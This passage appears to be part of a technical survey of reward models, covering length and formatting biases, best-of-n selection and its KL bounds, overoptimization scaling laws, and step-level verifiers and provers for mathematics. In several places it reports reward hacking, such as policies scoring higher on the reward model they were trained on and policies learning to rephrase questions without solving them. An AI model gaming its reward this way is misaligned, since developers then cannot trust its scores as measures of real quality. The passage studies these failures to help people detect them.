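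Fein and colleagues avoided the selection problem by changing length while keeping correctness fixed. For school mathematics questions, they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. All five reward models failed. An older one favoured padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the bias, penalised padding so much that short wrong answers often beat long correct ones.

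A developer therefore can't assume that a current reward model favours long answers, or rely on a standard length penalty to correct it. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer reward models, gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2 (a correlation of 0.27), but this is weak evidence of bias because longer answers on that benchmark may contain more information. The mathematics test is better evidence, although it covers only one kind of question.

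Formatting can also raise scores, and very little training data is enough to cause this. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard reward model on pairs of answers. In 0.7% of the pairs, an answer in bold was labelled better than the same answer without bold, and in 1.4%, an answer with a list was labelled better than the same answer without one. The model chose the bold version 89% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

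Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured the effect of formatting by removing it from 18,537 answers and leaving every other character in place. Removing only headers and bold text lowered the average score by 0.17 standard deviations, and removing only list markers lowered it by 0.03. Removing both lowered it by 0.49, well over twice the sum of the separate drops. Either kind of formatting seems to be enough for an answer to get most of the bonus, so a test that removes one at a time would underestimate the total.

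Other habits of style affect comparisons between models. Fein and colleagues found that the accuracy of the reward models they tested fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer opened with an expression of doubt. When the user had suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24 to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. A model that admits uncertainty or corrects its users would therefore rank lower for behaviour that many developers want.

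### Why a policy needs a different grader

These biases are much more serious when the reward model scores a policy that was trained on it. The policy's score rises during training partly because its answers improve and partly because the reward model overrates them, and the final score doesn't show how much comes from each.

Wang and colleagues estimated the size of the errors. They trained six policies for 600 steps each on a small reward model, then scored them with that model and with two stronger reward models not used in the training. On a common scale, the policies scored 0.68 to 0.71 standard deviations higher on the reward model they were trained on. If two models are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, an advantage of 0.7 standard deviations would give the trained policy a win rate of about 69%, which a developer could easily mistake for a real improvement.

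The true gap may be larger. Both of the stronger reward models belong to the Skywork series, and if they share some of the small one's errors, for instance about length, they would count the policies' gains from those errors as real quality. The same caution applies to a model trained on answers that a reward model filtered, and to a router that learned to predict its scores, because the grade in each case partly measures how well the system fits the reward model that grades it.

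When answers can be verified, the best replacement is a direct check, such as running the code or comparing the final number. For open-ended answers, blind human votes come closest to the gold reward but cost the most. A cheaper option is a grader with a different base model and different training data. In their *BiasReducer* experiments, for example, Liu and colleagues trained policies with a Mistral-based reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. They collected separate ratings for quality, unnecessary length and excessive agreement with the user, which makes it easier to see when a policy has improved on one at the expense of another.

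Several graders are better than one, but averaging their scores does not remove a preference for long answers that they all share. *Creativity Benchmark* recommends using judges from several companies, taking the median of their rankings and regularly comparing them with human ratings. It still advises against choosing between models on automated judgments alone, which is sensible for marketing ideas because the judges agreed so poorly with people. In general chat, Athene-RM-70B came within about two places of the human ranking, so an independent reward model is good enough there to narrow a long list of candidates. Human votes can then decide between the few that remain.

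## Selecting the best of several outputs from a different model

Best-of-n uses the reward model's scores to select which of a policy's answers the user receives, whereas grading only scores the answers. Developers use it to improve a finished policy without changing its weights. They can pair any reward model with any policy that gives different answers to the same prompt.

### How best-of-n works

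The policy independently samples n outputs for the same prompt, and the developer's program returns the one that the reward model scores highest. A process reward model can also be used if its step scores are first combined into one score per output.

Researchers don't need a new experiment for each value of n. They sample one large pool of N outputs per prompt, sort it from the lowest score to the highest, and calculate what best-of-n would return on average over every subset of size n. If qᵢ is the true quality of the output in position i, that average is

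Σ qᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The output in position i wins when the other n − 1 members of the subset all come from the i − 1 positions below it.

Best-of-n also changes the distribution of outputs that users see. Its KL divergence from the original policy has a simple upper bound:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.84 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

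The KL divergence between the best of n outputs and the policy can be derived from each output's rank u, the share of the policy's outputs that score lower. For a single random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n outputs, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 outputs must all fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this density, which equals log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

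The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. When a policy repeats outputs, the true divergence is smaller than the derived value. If the policy always writes the same answer, best-of-16 changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

The bound doesn't depend on how good the reward model is. Picking the alphabetically last output would give the same 1.84 nats as picking with an excellent reward model.

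### Why only the order within one set matters

The arbitrary constant for each prompt and the scale of the scores cause problems for scoring but not for selection, because neither changes which output scores highest. Selection also avoids part of the bias towards related models. If a reward model gives every Llama answer an extra half point, all 16 samples from a Llama policy get it, so their ranking doesn't change. A bias towards longer answers still affects selection when the samples differ in length.

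Selection doesn't require the whole order to be right, so pairwise accuracy can mislead. Sixteen outputs form 120 pairs, of which only 15 include the best output. A reward model that ranks the best output first and orders the other 15 at random gets about 56% of the pairs right, yet it always picks the best output. A reward model that always picks the worst output can still get 88% of the pairs right if it orders the other 15 correctly.

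### How the policy's variety changes the gain

Suppose the true quality of a policy's outputs for one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Suppose also that the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation e. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

Let mₙ be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.77 for n = 16. The winning score is on average mₙ·√(s² + e²) above the mean. By the variance formula that Gao and colleagues derived for this kind of noise, a share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real quality. Multiplying the two gives

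expected gain = mₙ · s² / √(s² + e²)

The chance that the reward model ranks a random pair correctly is ½ + arcsin(s/√(s² + e²))/π. The table shows both for n = 16 and e = 1, along with the gain from a perfect reward model for comparison.

| Spread of true quality (s) | Pairwise accuracy | Gain | Gain with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 3.16 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.25 | 1.77 |
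| 0.5 | 65% | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The reward model has the same error in every row, and only the policy changes. When s drops from 1 to 0.5, the gain falls by more than two thirds. Half of the gain would disappear even with a perfect reward model, because the samples differ less in quality. The rest of the loss comes from the reward model's errors, which are now larger than the differences in quality. mₙ grows so slowly with extra samples that restoring a gain of 1.25 at s = 0.5 would take roughly 50 million samples per prompt.

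A reward model's accuracy depends on the policy whose outputs it scores. A developer who measured 75% accuracy on a policy with varied outputs should expect lower accuracy on a policy whose 16 answers are nearly alike.

When Frick and colleagues built the PPE benchmark, they found that some models wrote almost the same program every time for a given problem in MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python exercises. The researchers then asked the models to add comments explaining each part of the code, which made the outputs longer and more varied.

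### The same reward models on four policies

PPE directly tests reward models on several policies. In 2024, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 outputs per prompt from each of four language models. The prompts came from five benchmarks with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. They dropped prompts that a policy always or never got right, along with most of those where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its outputs were correct. They then used each of 13 reward models, and a rule that picks the longest output, to select one output from each set of 32. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the 14 selectors, averaged over the benchmarks.

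| Selector | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 68.1 | 62.9 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61.7 | 61.8 | 58.3 | 48.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62.9 | 58.5 | 50.2 | 59.2 |
| Longest output | 46.3 | 42.5 | 31.7 | 35.5 |

The prompts differ between policies, so scores can be compared fairly only within a column. Athene-RM-70B came first on all four policies, but the order below it changed a lot. Nemotron came second of 14 on Llama's outputs and ninth on Claude's, while OffsetBias came tenth on Llama's and second on Claude's. With about 640 prompts per policy, the gaps of 8 and 11 points between these two reward models are unlikely to be due to chance.

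OffsetBias was built on a Llama 3 model, but this gave it no visible advantage on Llama's outputs. Frick and colleagues don't explain the reversals. Perhaps the policies make different kinds of mistakes, and each reward model detects some kinds better than others. For a new policy, a reward model that did best on every other policy tested is a reasonable choice, but a lead of a few points on one other policy is weak evidence that it will do best on the new one.

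### RewardBench 2's selection experiment

Malik and colleagues tested whether a benchmark score predicts how well a reward model selects outputs. They generated 16 outputs for each prompt in seven evaluations with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Tulu trained only to imitate good answers. Two of the evaluations test mathematics, and the others cover code, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and open-ended chat. For each of 113 reward models, they took the highest-scoring output for each prompt as the answer and calculated the policy's score on each evaluation.

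The average selection result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average score on RewardBench 2. The benchmark's Factuality domain predicted selection results best overall, and its Math domain predicted them well on the mathematics and coding evaluations. Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, and Ties predicted them less well, probably because none of the seven evaluations measures those skills directly.

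This result comes from one fairly weak policy. Malik and colleagues also tried the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but dropped them because too many of their 16 outputs were correct. When 15 of 16 answers are right, even a poor reward model usually picks a right one, so the results barely distinguish good reward models from bad ones. With these stronger policies, the evaluations also stopped correlating with one another. The 0.87 correlation may not hold for the stronger policies that developers now use, at least on tasks where most of their outputs are correct.

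The correlation also depends on which reward models are in the sample. Malik and colleagues list both scores for 17 reward models, and the correlation works out at 0.92 across all of them. It falls to 0.66 without three very weak models, which the researchers trained on deliberately reversed labels. The benchmark is thus much more useful for identifying a bad reward model than for choosing between two decent ones.

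Among the other 14 reward models, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were best at selecting among Tulu's outputs, scoring 54.7 to 56.4. The best Tulu-based reward model scored 53.8. A reward model can evidently select well without sharing a lineage with the model that produced the outputs, even though the same Llama-based reward models did poorly when the researchers used them to train Tulu.

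The source of the comparisons seems to matter more. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons scored 65.6 and 66.7 on the benchmark but only 49.2 and 50.0 in selection. Of the six trained only on Tulu's comparisons with correct labels, five scored lower on the benchmark (55.6 to 60.0) but higher in selection (51.2 to 53.6). Tulu's comparisons include outputs from the policy used in this experiment, which may be why they helped. But Tulu's dataset is more than three times the size of Skywork's, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

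### Scaling laws for larger n

In the noise example, a larger n always helps, if only slightly. With real reward models, it can lead to overoptimization. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that one formula fits the rise and fall of the gold reward under best-of-n well:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold reward over the original policy. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gain rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak because KL is the square of d.

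For best-of-n, it can take a very large number of samples for the gain to fall to zero. If the gain peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, it would reach zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. Under this law, a developer who uses two or three times too many samples loses little.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running best-of-n with n = 60,000. The formula still fit, which is stronger evidence for it than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they remained more reliable as n grew. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

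They also used the same reward model to select outputs from policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from selection, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. This suggests that a safe n can carry over from one policy to another, though only if the policies are closely related. Both were GPT-3 models trained on the same demonstrations, and the reward models were trained on comparisons of outputs from this kind of policy.

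Gao and colleagues suspect that β mostly reflects outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If so, β might be larger when the reward model scores a different policy's outputs, because even that policy's ordinary outputs can differ from that data.

### Falling curves in PPE

The PPE results are closer to this situation, since the reward models were already finished and most came from other teams. Frick and colleagues plotted the share of correct choices against the number of samples, K, from 1 to 32. They report each curve's highest point and its value at K = 32.

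On all four policies, every selector ended below its own maximum, by 1.6 to 13 percentage points on average over the benchmarks. The small gaps could be noise, because the maximum of a noisy curve is nearly always slightly above its end. Larger gaps, such as InternLM2-7B-Reward's fall from 56.5% to 46.2% on Claude 3 Haiku's outputs, are harder to explain that way. Selecting from 32 samples allows a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats, so selection with an off-the-shelf reward model can start to give worse results while the divergence is still small.

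The problem was clearest on MBPP-Plus, where many reward models did worse as K grew. Frick and colleagues also tested the reward models on pairs with one correct and one incorrect output from the same policy. On MBPP-Plus, InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the correct program only 44% of the time and Nemotron 49%, which may explain the decline. A reward model that usually prefers the wrong program can make results worse from the second sample on. InternLM2 chose correctly 73% of the time on mathematics, so it wasn't a poor selector in general.

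Length may be part of the explanation. The longer program was correct in only 31% of the MBPP-Plus pairs, so any preference for long answers would have made a reward model choose wrongly more often. OffsetBias chose correctly for 74% of the same pairs, so a reward model could often identify the correct program.

### Why rare errors become common

A mathematical account of this decline comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They measure the reward model's error on the policy's own outputs:

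ε² = the average, over outputs y from the policy π₀, of (proxy reward − gold reward)²

A reward model with a small ε² can still have a serious flaw. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model is exactly right, except that it scores one kind of worthless output above everything else. The policy writes such an output once in 1,000 tries, so ε² is only 0.001. With a single sample, users get the bad output 0.1% of the time. When the reward model picks from 16 samples, they get it 1.6% of the time, and when it picks from 1,000, 63% of the time.

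Now a developer uses the same reward model with a policy that writes this kind of output once in 50 tries. With n still at 16, users get one 28% of the time. Testing the reward model on random outputs from the first policy would probably have missed the flaw.

In general, best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely as it was before. The average squared error among the selected outputs can therefore rise to nε², and the typical error to √(nε²). A small n has its own cost, because the samples may not include a good answer. Huang and colleagues describe this with the policy's coverage of a better policy π*:

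C = the average, over outputs y from π*, of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

If π* always gives one particular excellent answer and π₀ gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. Once n is somewhat larger than C, and up to a constant factor, the expected reward of best-of-n falls short of that of π* by at most

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(nε²)

where R is the highest possible reward. The part with C shrinks as n grows, while √(nε²) increases, so the best n lies somewhere in between. Huang and colleagues also prove that the growing loss is real in some cases and not just a weakness of the bound. These are worst cases, though, and the researchers note that average squared error may make the bound too pessimistic.

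Both C and ε depend on the policy, so a developer who changes the policy but keeps the reward model may need a different n. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues used one reward model to select from several policies. Accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the proxy reward kept increasing.

### How much more data helps

The reward model's training data also limits what selection can achieve. In a simplified setting, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that the gain over the original policy is at most

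σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is now the KL divergence, M is the number of training comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are suitable answers to a given prompt.

The data limits how good the selected output can be. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and on average 2pM of these suit the prompt. The best of m normally distributed values is roughly σ·√(2 log m) above the mean. The comparisons contain no information about any other output, so its expected quality is average.

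To test the formula, the researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest gold reward each one reached. For the smallest reward models, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

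The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

In this experiment, the comparisons and the test samples came from the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. If the reward model is reused on a different policy, many of the comparisons it was trained on may provide little information about the new policy's outputs. The effective M would then be smaller than the number of comparisons in the dataset, and selection would stop helping at a lower n. The researchers did not test this on a second policy.

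### A less greedy way to select

Best-of-n has only one setting, so a developer who wants more candidates must also accept more pressure on the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the two. Each of the n samples gets a weight:

w(y) = max{0, (proxy reward of y − λ) / β}

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1. It then draws fresh samples from the policy, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and stops once it accepts one.

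Suppose a policy writes four outputs equally often, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. If β is 0.3, then λ ≈ 0.27, so the lowest-scoring output gets no weight. The method returns the other three 11%, 28% and 61% of the time, respectively. Best-of-4 applied to these outputs would always return the one scoring 1.0.

No output can become more than about R/β times as likely as before, however many samples the algorithm draws. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the flawed output that the policy produces once in 1,000 tries would reach the user at most about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000.

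The drawback is that the algorithm often rejects the highest-scoring output even when the reward model is right about it. The best β also depends on C and ε, which a developer rarely knows for a new policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β and enough samples, the expected reward can't drop below a certain level as n grows, though it can still decline towards that level if it starts higher. In their GSM8K experiment, the algorithm avoided the late fall in accuracy that occurred with best-of-n.

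## Step-by-step verifiers applied to another model's reasoning

A single bad step can make a long mathematical solution wrong, so a process reward model, also called a verifier, scores each step. Developers use these scores to choose between complete solutions (best-of-n), often by comparing each solution's lowest-scoring step, or to guide the policy as it generates a solution.

Process reward models for mathematics usually learn to predict a label for each step instead of learning from preference pairs, because a program can check the final answer. The score is a probability, so it has a fixed scale, unlike scores learned from comparisons. With the most common kind of label, however, it is the probability that one particular policy will reach the correct answer from that step.

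### How developers label the steps

The first large set of step labels, OpenAI's PRM800K, came from human annotators who judged whether each step was correct. This is expensive, so most later work follows a method called Math-Shepherd, which needs no annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, applied it as follows:

1. A policy writes 15 solutions to each problem, divided into steps.
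2. For every step, the policy starts from the solution up to that point and finishes it 16 times.
3. A program checks the 16 final answers.
4. The step's label depends on how many of them are right.

They did this with two policies and collected about 1.5 million step labels from each, which implies roughly 24 million completions per policy.

In the simplest version, the label is the share of completions that succeed. It estimates

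Q(step) = the chance that policy π reaches the right answer from this step

where π is the policy that wrote the completions. A stricter-sounding alternative, the hard label, is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues propose a label between these two:

label = (1/η) · log(average of e^(ηr))

Here r is 1 for a completion with the right answer and 0 otherwise. A small η gives almost the plain share of correct completions, and a very large η gives the hard label.

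### The same step, two solvers

Suppose a problem asks for the real solutions of an equation in x⁴ and x², and a solution correctly begins by substituting u = x². A strong solver reaches the right answer from there 90% of the time. A weak solver often forgets to convert u back to x and succeeds only 20% of the time. The same step therefore gets a label of 0.9 from the strong solver and 0.2 from the weak one.

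Low labels from the weak solver don't affect selection if they are low for every step, because the order of the steps stays the same. But suppose another correct first step is to factor the equation directly, and from there the strong solver succeeds 70% of the time and the weak one 50%. A verifier trained on the weak solver's completions scores factoring higher. If the strong solver chooses that step, its chance of success falls from 90% to 70%.

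The other kinds of label reduce the gap between the solvers. With η = 2, the substitution scores 0.95 with the strong solver and 0.41 with the weak one. With hard labels and 16 completions, it is labeled 1 about 97% of the time even with the weak solver. But hard labels can also mark wrong steps as correct. If a solver recovers from a wrong step once in ten tries, that step still has an 81% chance of a positive label.

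Labels that record only whether a step is correct don't depend on which model continues the solution. An annotator would mark both the substitution and the factoring as correct. Because these labels don't rank the two steps, they don't show which is more useful to a given solver, or favor the wrong one. A verifier trained on them can still struggle with steps written by another policy, because its training data came from particular models.

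Success rates can mislabel steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes wrong steps that get high labels because the policy later corrects itself, and correct steps that get low labels because its later reasoning fails. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026), the model took solutions that had reached correct answers and finished them again from the first 90% of their reasoning. For short solutions to hard problems, the new endings were right only 74% of the time on average.

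The difference between a step's success rate and its correctness is smaller with a capable solver. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, show that the two are equal if the solver never errs after a correct step and never recovers from a wrong one. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct complete 256 solutions 32 times from each step. Its success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. Developers can also ask a language model to judge the steps directly. According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), an earlier study found that this produces better training data than repeated completion.

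### Smaller gains on stronger policies

Zhang and colleagues used their verifiers to choose among solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The solutions came from the policies that had produced the verifiers' training data and from two stronger policies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a single solution and for the one a verifier chose from 64. The last column divides the gain by the percentage that the policy got wrong on its own, since a stronger policy has less room to improve.

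| Policy | Policy behind the verifier's data | Single solution | Best of 64 | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | the same | 29.4 | 41.3 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | the same | 42.8 | 53.5 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 51.0 | 57.0 | 12% |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2 | 70.4 | 12% |

Both verifiers helped a policy stronger than the one they had learned from, but they helped less. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the verifier having learned to give low scores to steps from which the weak policy failed, even though a stronger policy might succeed from them, as in the two-solver example.

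There were also signs of overoptimization. On OpenMath2's solutions, accuracy with the verifier didn't improve beyond 8 samples, and with a verifier trained on plain success rates it fell from 69.3% at 16 samples to 68.3% at 64. An outcome reward model trained on Mistral's solutions did worse, because choosing among 64 of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's solutions gave 88.1% on the easier GSM8K problems, no better than the 88.2% for a single solution.

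The experiment can't show how much of the smaller gain comes from changing the policy, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a verifier on the strong policy's own solutions for comparison. The problems that a strong policy still gets wrong are harder, so even that verifier might have removed fewer errors.

Li and Li's results suggest that the gap in strength matters more than the change of policy. They trained verifiers on the public Math-Shepherd data, which came from a fine-tuned Mistral model, and tested them on three policies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 for two training losses.

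| Policy | Single solution | Standard loss, best of 8 | Standard loss, best of 128 | Ranking loss, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 33.6 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 30.4 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4 | 43.6 | 39.8 | 51.4 |

The standard verifier helped MuggleMath-13B, another weak policy, as much as it helped the Mistral policy. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, most of the verifier's gain at 8 samples had disappeared by 128 samples.

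The last column shows that the labels were only part of the problem, because both verifiers learned from the same ones. The standard loss treats every step separately, while Li and Li's ranking loss compares the steps of a solution with each other. It favours scores that rise from one correct step to the next, with wrong steps scored below all the correct ones by a margin. With the margin used here, the ranking loss slightly lowered accuracy on the two weak policies' solutions but raised it by 11.6 points on Llama's. A larger margin raised accuracy on all three, again most on Llama's.

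One of Llama's solutions contains a sign error in the fourth step. The standard verifier's score fell only from 0.85 to 0.63 at that step, whereas the ranking verifier's estimate fell from 0.48 to 0.004. A single example is weak evidence, but a verifier whose score drops so little at an error is more likely to pick a wrong solution when choosing among 128.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained process reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on solutions from the GLM series of models. They then used these verifiers to select among solutions from two policies of similar size, GLM4-9B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On mathematics, the process reward models generally did better than outcome reward models for both policies, so the advantage of scoring steps extended to a model outside the GLM series.

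Changing the subject matter caused more problems. Hou and colleagues had step labels only for mathematics. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, selection with the smaller verifier gave very poor results for both policies, while selection with the larger one worked about as well as with the outcome reward model. A developer who reuses a verifier should therefore check which subjects its step labels covered, even if the policy stays the same.

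### Choosing at every step

A verifier can also guide a solution while the policy is writing it. In beam search, the policy writes several possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and the policy continues each of the highest-scoring few in several ways. This repeats until the solutions are finished.

Errors can accumulate in such a search. If the search keeps one branch at a time and verifier errors make it discard the only good branch 5% of the time at each step, the good branch survives a ten-step solution about 60% of the time. Keeping more branches reduces the risk, but a verifier that consistently underrates one kind of step can still eliminate every branch that contains it. In best-of-n, by contrast, the policy finishes every solution before the verifier rejects any.

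In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared these methods using public verifiers and policies from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 series. They measured how often the final answer was right on MATH500 and on the harder AIME24 competition. When Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math verifiers guided search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, results improved markedly as the budget grew. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow verifiers, search did worse than a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer. For those verifiers, best-of-n usually worked better than search.

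Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are hard to generalize across policies. Their results support a weaker claim, because the best verifiers worked well with both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the worst did poorly with both. The experiment also had no verifier trained on each policy's own solutions, so some of the bad results may come from bad verifiers rather than the change of policy.

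The comparison shows that building a verifier from the same model as the policy does not ensure that it guides the policy well. Both RLHFlow verifiers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also one of the policies, but they were trained on solutions generated by Mistral and DeepSeek models. They guided the Llama policy badly, while verifiers built on Qwen models guided it well.

A verifier's training data can also affect how the policy writes, so changing verifiers may change the length of the answers. With the same policy and budget, search used nearly twice as many tokens with the RLHFlow verifier trained on DeepSeek's solutions as with the one trained on Mistral's. DeepSeek's solutions averaged 333 tokens, compared with 237 for Mistral's, and their steps were also longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that these longer training examples explain the difference in token use.

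Combining the verifier's scores with a vote can recover most of the accuracy lost by relying on the verifier alone. With Skywork-PRM-7B, choosing the solution whose lowest-scoring step was rated highest gave 83.0% on MATH500, against 86.8% for a majority vote. Adding up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer gave 86.6%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, every method that used the verifier's scores gave between 87.4% and 87.8%. Liu and colleagues credit its training data, from which a language model had removed wrong steps labelled as correct. Even so, it barely improved on the majority vote at this final stage.

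### The case for a different solver

The transfer experiments suggest that step labels should come from the policy that the verifier will guide. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that it is better to take the labels from a different policy, which they call the prover. The "base policy" is their term for the one they want to improve.

They also change what the score measures. A step earns credit for the change it makes to the prover's chance of success:

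A(step) = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step)

This is an advantage like the one that Knox and colleagues studied, but calculated for the prover instead of an ideal policy. Suppose one partial solution goes from a 55% chance of success to 50%, and another goes from 20% to 40%. A search with room for only one would keep the first if it compared the final percentages, although its latest step made things worse. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a combined score:

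score = Q(base policy) + α · A(prover)

The base policy is a poor choice of prover for two reasons. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm already calculates the base policy's advantages from the final outcomes, so adding them again provides no information. And if the base policy almost always fails, its chance of success is close to zero before and after every step, so its advantages are too small to guide a search.

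A prover can also be too strong. If it can solve the problem from any starting point, its chance of success is equally high after a useful step and after a restatement of the question. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on strong provers' success rates, the policies learned to rephrase the question without ever solving it.

A good prover has to meet two conditions:

- **It distinguishes the base policy's steps.** The variance of the prover's advantage over the steps that the base policy might take should be large.
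- **It doesn't contradict the base policy too much.** The average product of the prover's advantage and the base policy's advantage should not be strongly negative.

Setlur and colleagues prove, for an idealised form of training, that the guaranteed improvement grows with the variance and shrinks as the two policies disagree. The weak solver from the earlier example fails the second condition as a prover for the strong one. If each solver substitutes and factors equally often, the advantages of substituting and factoring are −0.15 and +0.15 for the weak solver, and +0.10 and −0.10 for the strong solver. The weak solver's advantages separate the two steps clearly but favour factoring, which is the worse step for the strong solver, so the average product of the two solvers' advantages is −0.015.

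A safer prover is the base policy given several attempts. If the base policy succeeds from a step with probability Q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Allowing more attempts never reverses the order of two steps, but it changes the gap between their success probabilities. The table shows this gap for a hard problem, where the base policy's chances after two possible steps are 5% and 15%, and for an easier one, where they are 30% and 50%.

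| Attempts (K) | Gap on the hard problem | Gap on the easier problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.19 | less than 0.001 |

Four attempts nearly triple the gap on the hard problem and shrink it only slightly on the easier one. With 32 attempts, the prover almost always solves the easier problem, so its success rate no longer distinguishes the steps. In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Setlur and colleagues also found that K = 4 worked better in beam search than smaller or larger values.

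Gemma models of three sizes served as provers for each other. The best prover was the 9B model for the 2B policy and the 27B model for the 9B policy. For the 27B policy, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model. Reinforcement learning with these step scores raised accuracy by more than 7% over training with an outcome reward model. In this training, the 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and 9B policies.

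This evidence does not justify borrowing an arbitrary verifier. The provers and base policies were all Gemma models fine-tuned on the same mathematics data, which probably kept their judgments similar. The combined score also includes the base policy's own chance of success, which the prover only supplements. A downloaded verifier trained on another policy's success rates does not include this information about the policy in use.

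Training a policy only on a separate verifier's scores can fail badly. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on scores from public process reward models, without any correct answers. With two ReasonFlux verifiers, the policy's accuracy fell from about 53% to 2.2% and 0%. With a third verifier, PURE-PRM-7B, it rose to 55.2% after 20 steps, then fell to 0% around step 40. *Cross-Model Entropy* argues that a policy can exploit a verifier from another lineage less easily than its own consistency. That may be true, but these collapses happened with separate verifiers.

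### Reasoning verifiers and value probes

Newer verifiers often write out a check of the solution before they score it. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains one that can also run Python code. It checks a solution forwards, from the problem to the answer, and backwards, from the answer to the problem's conditions. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of +1 if its verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. The score is the probability it assigns to the verdict "True", so it doesn't depend on how well another policy would continue the solution.

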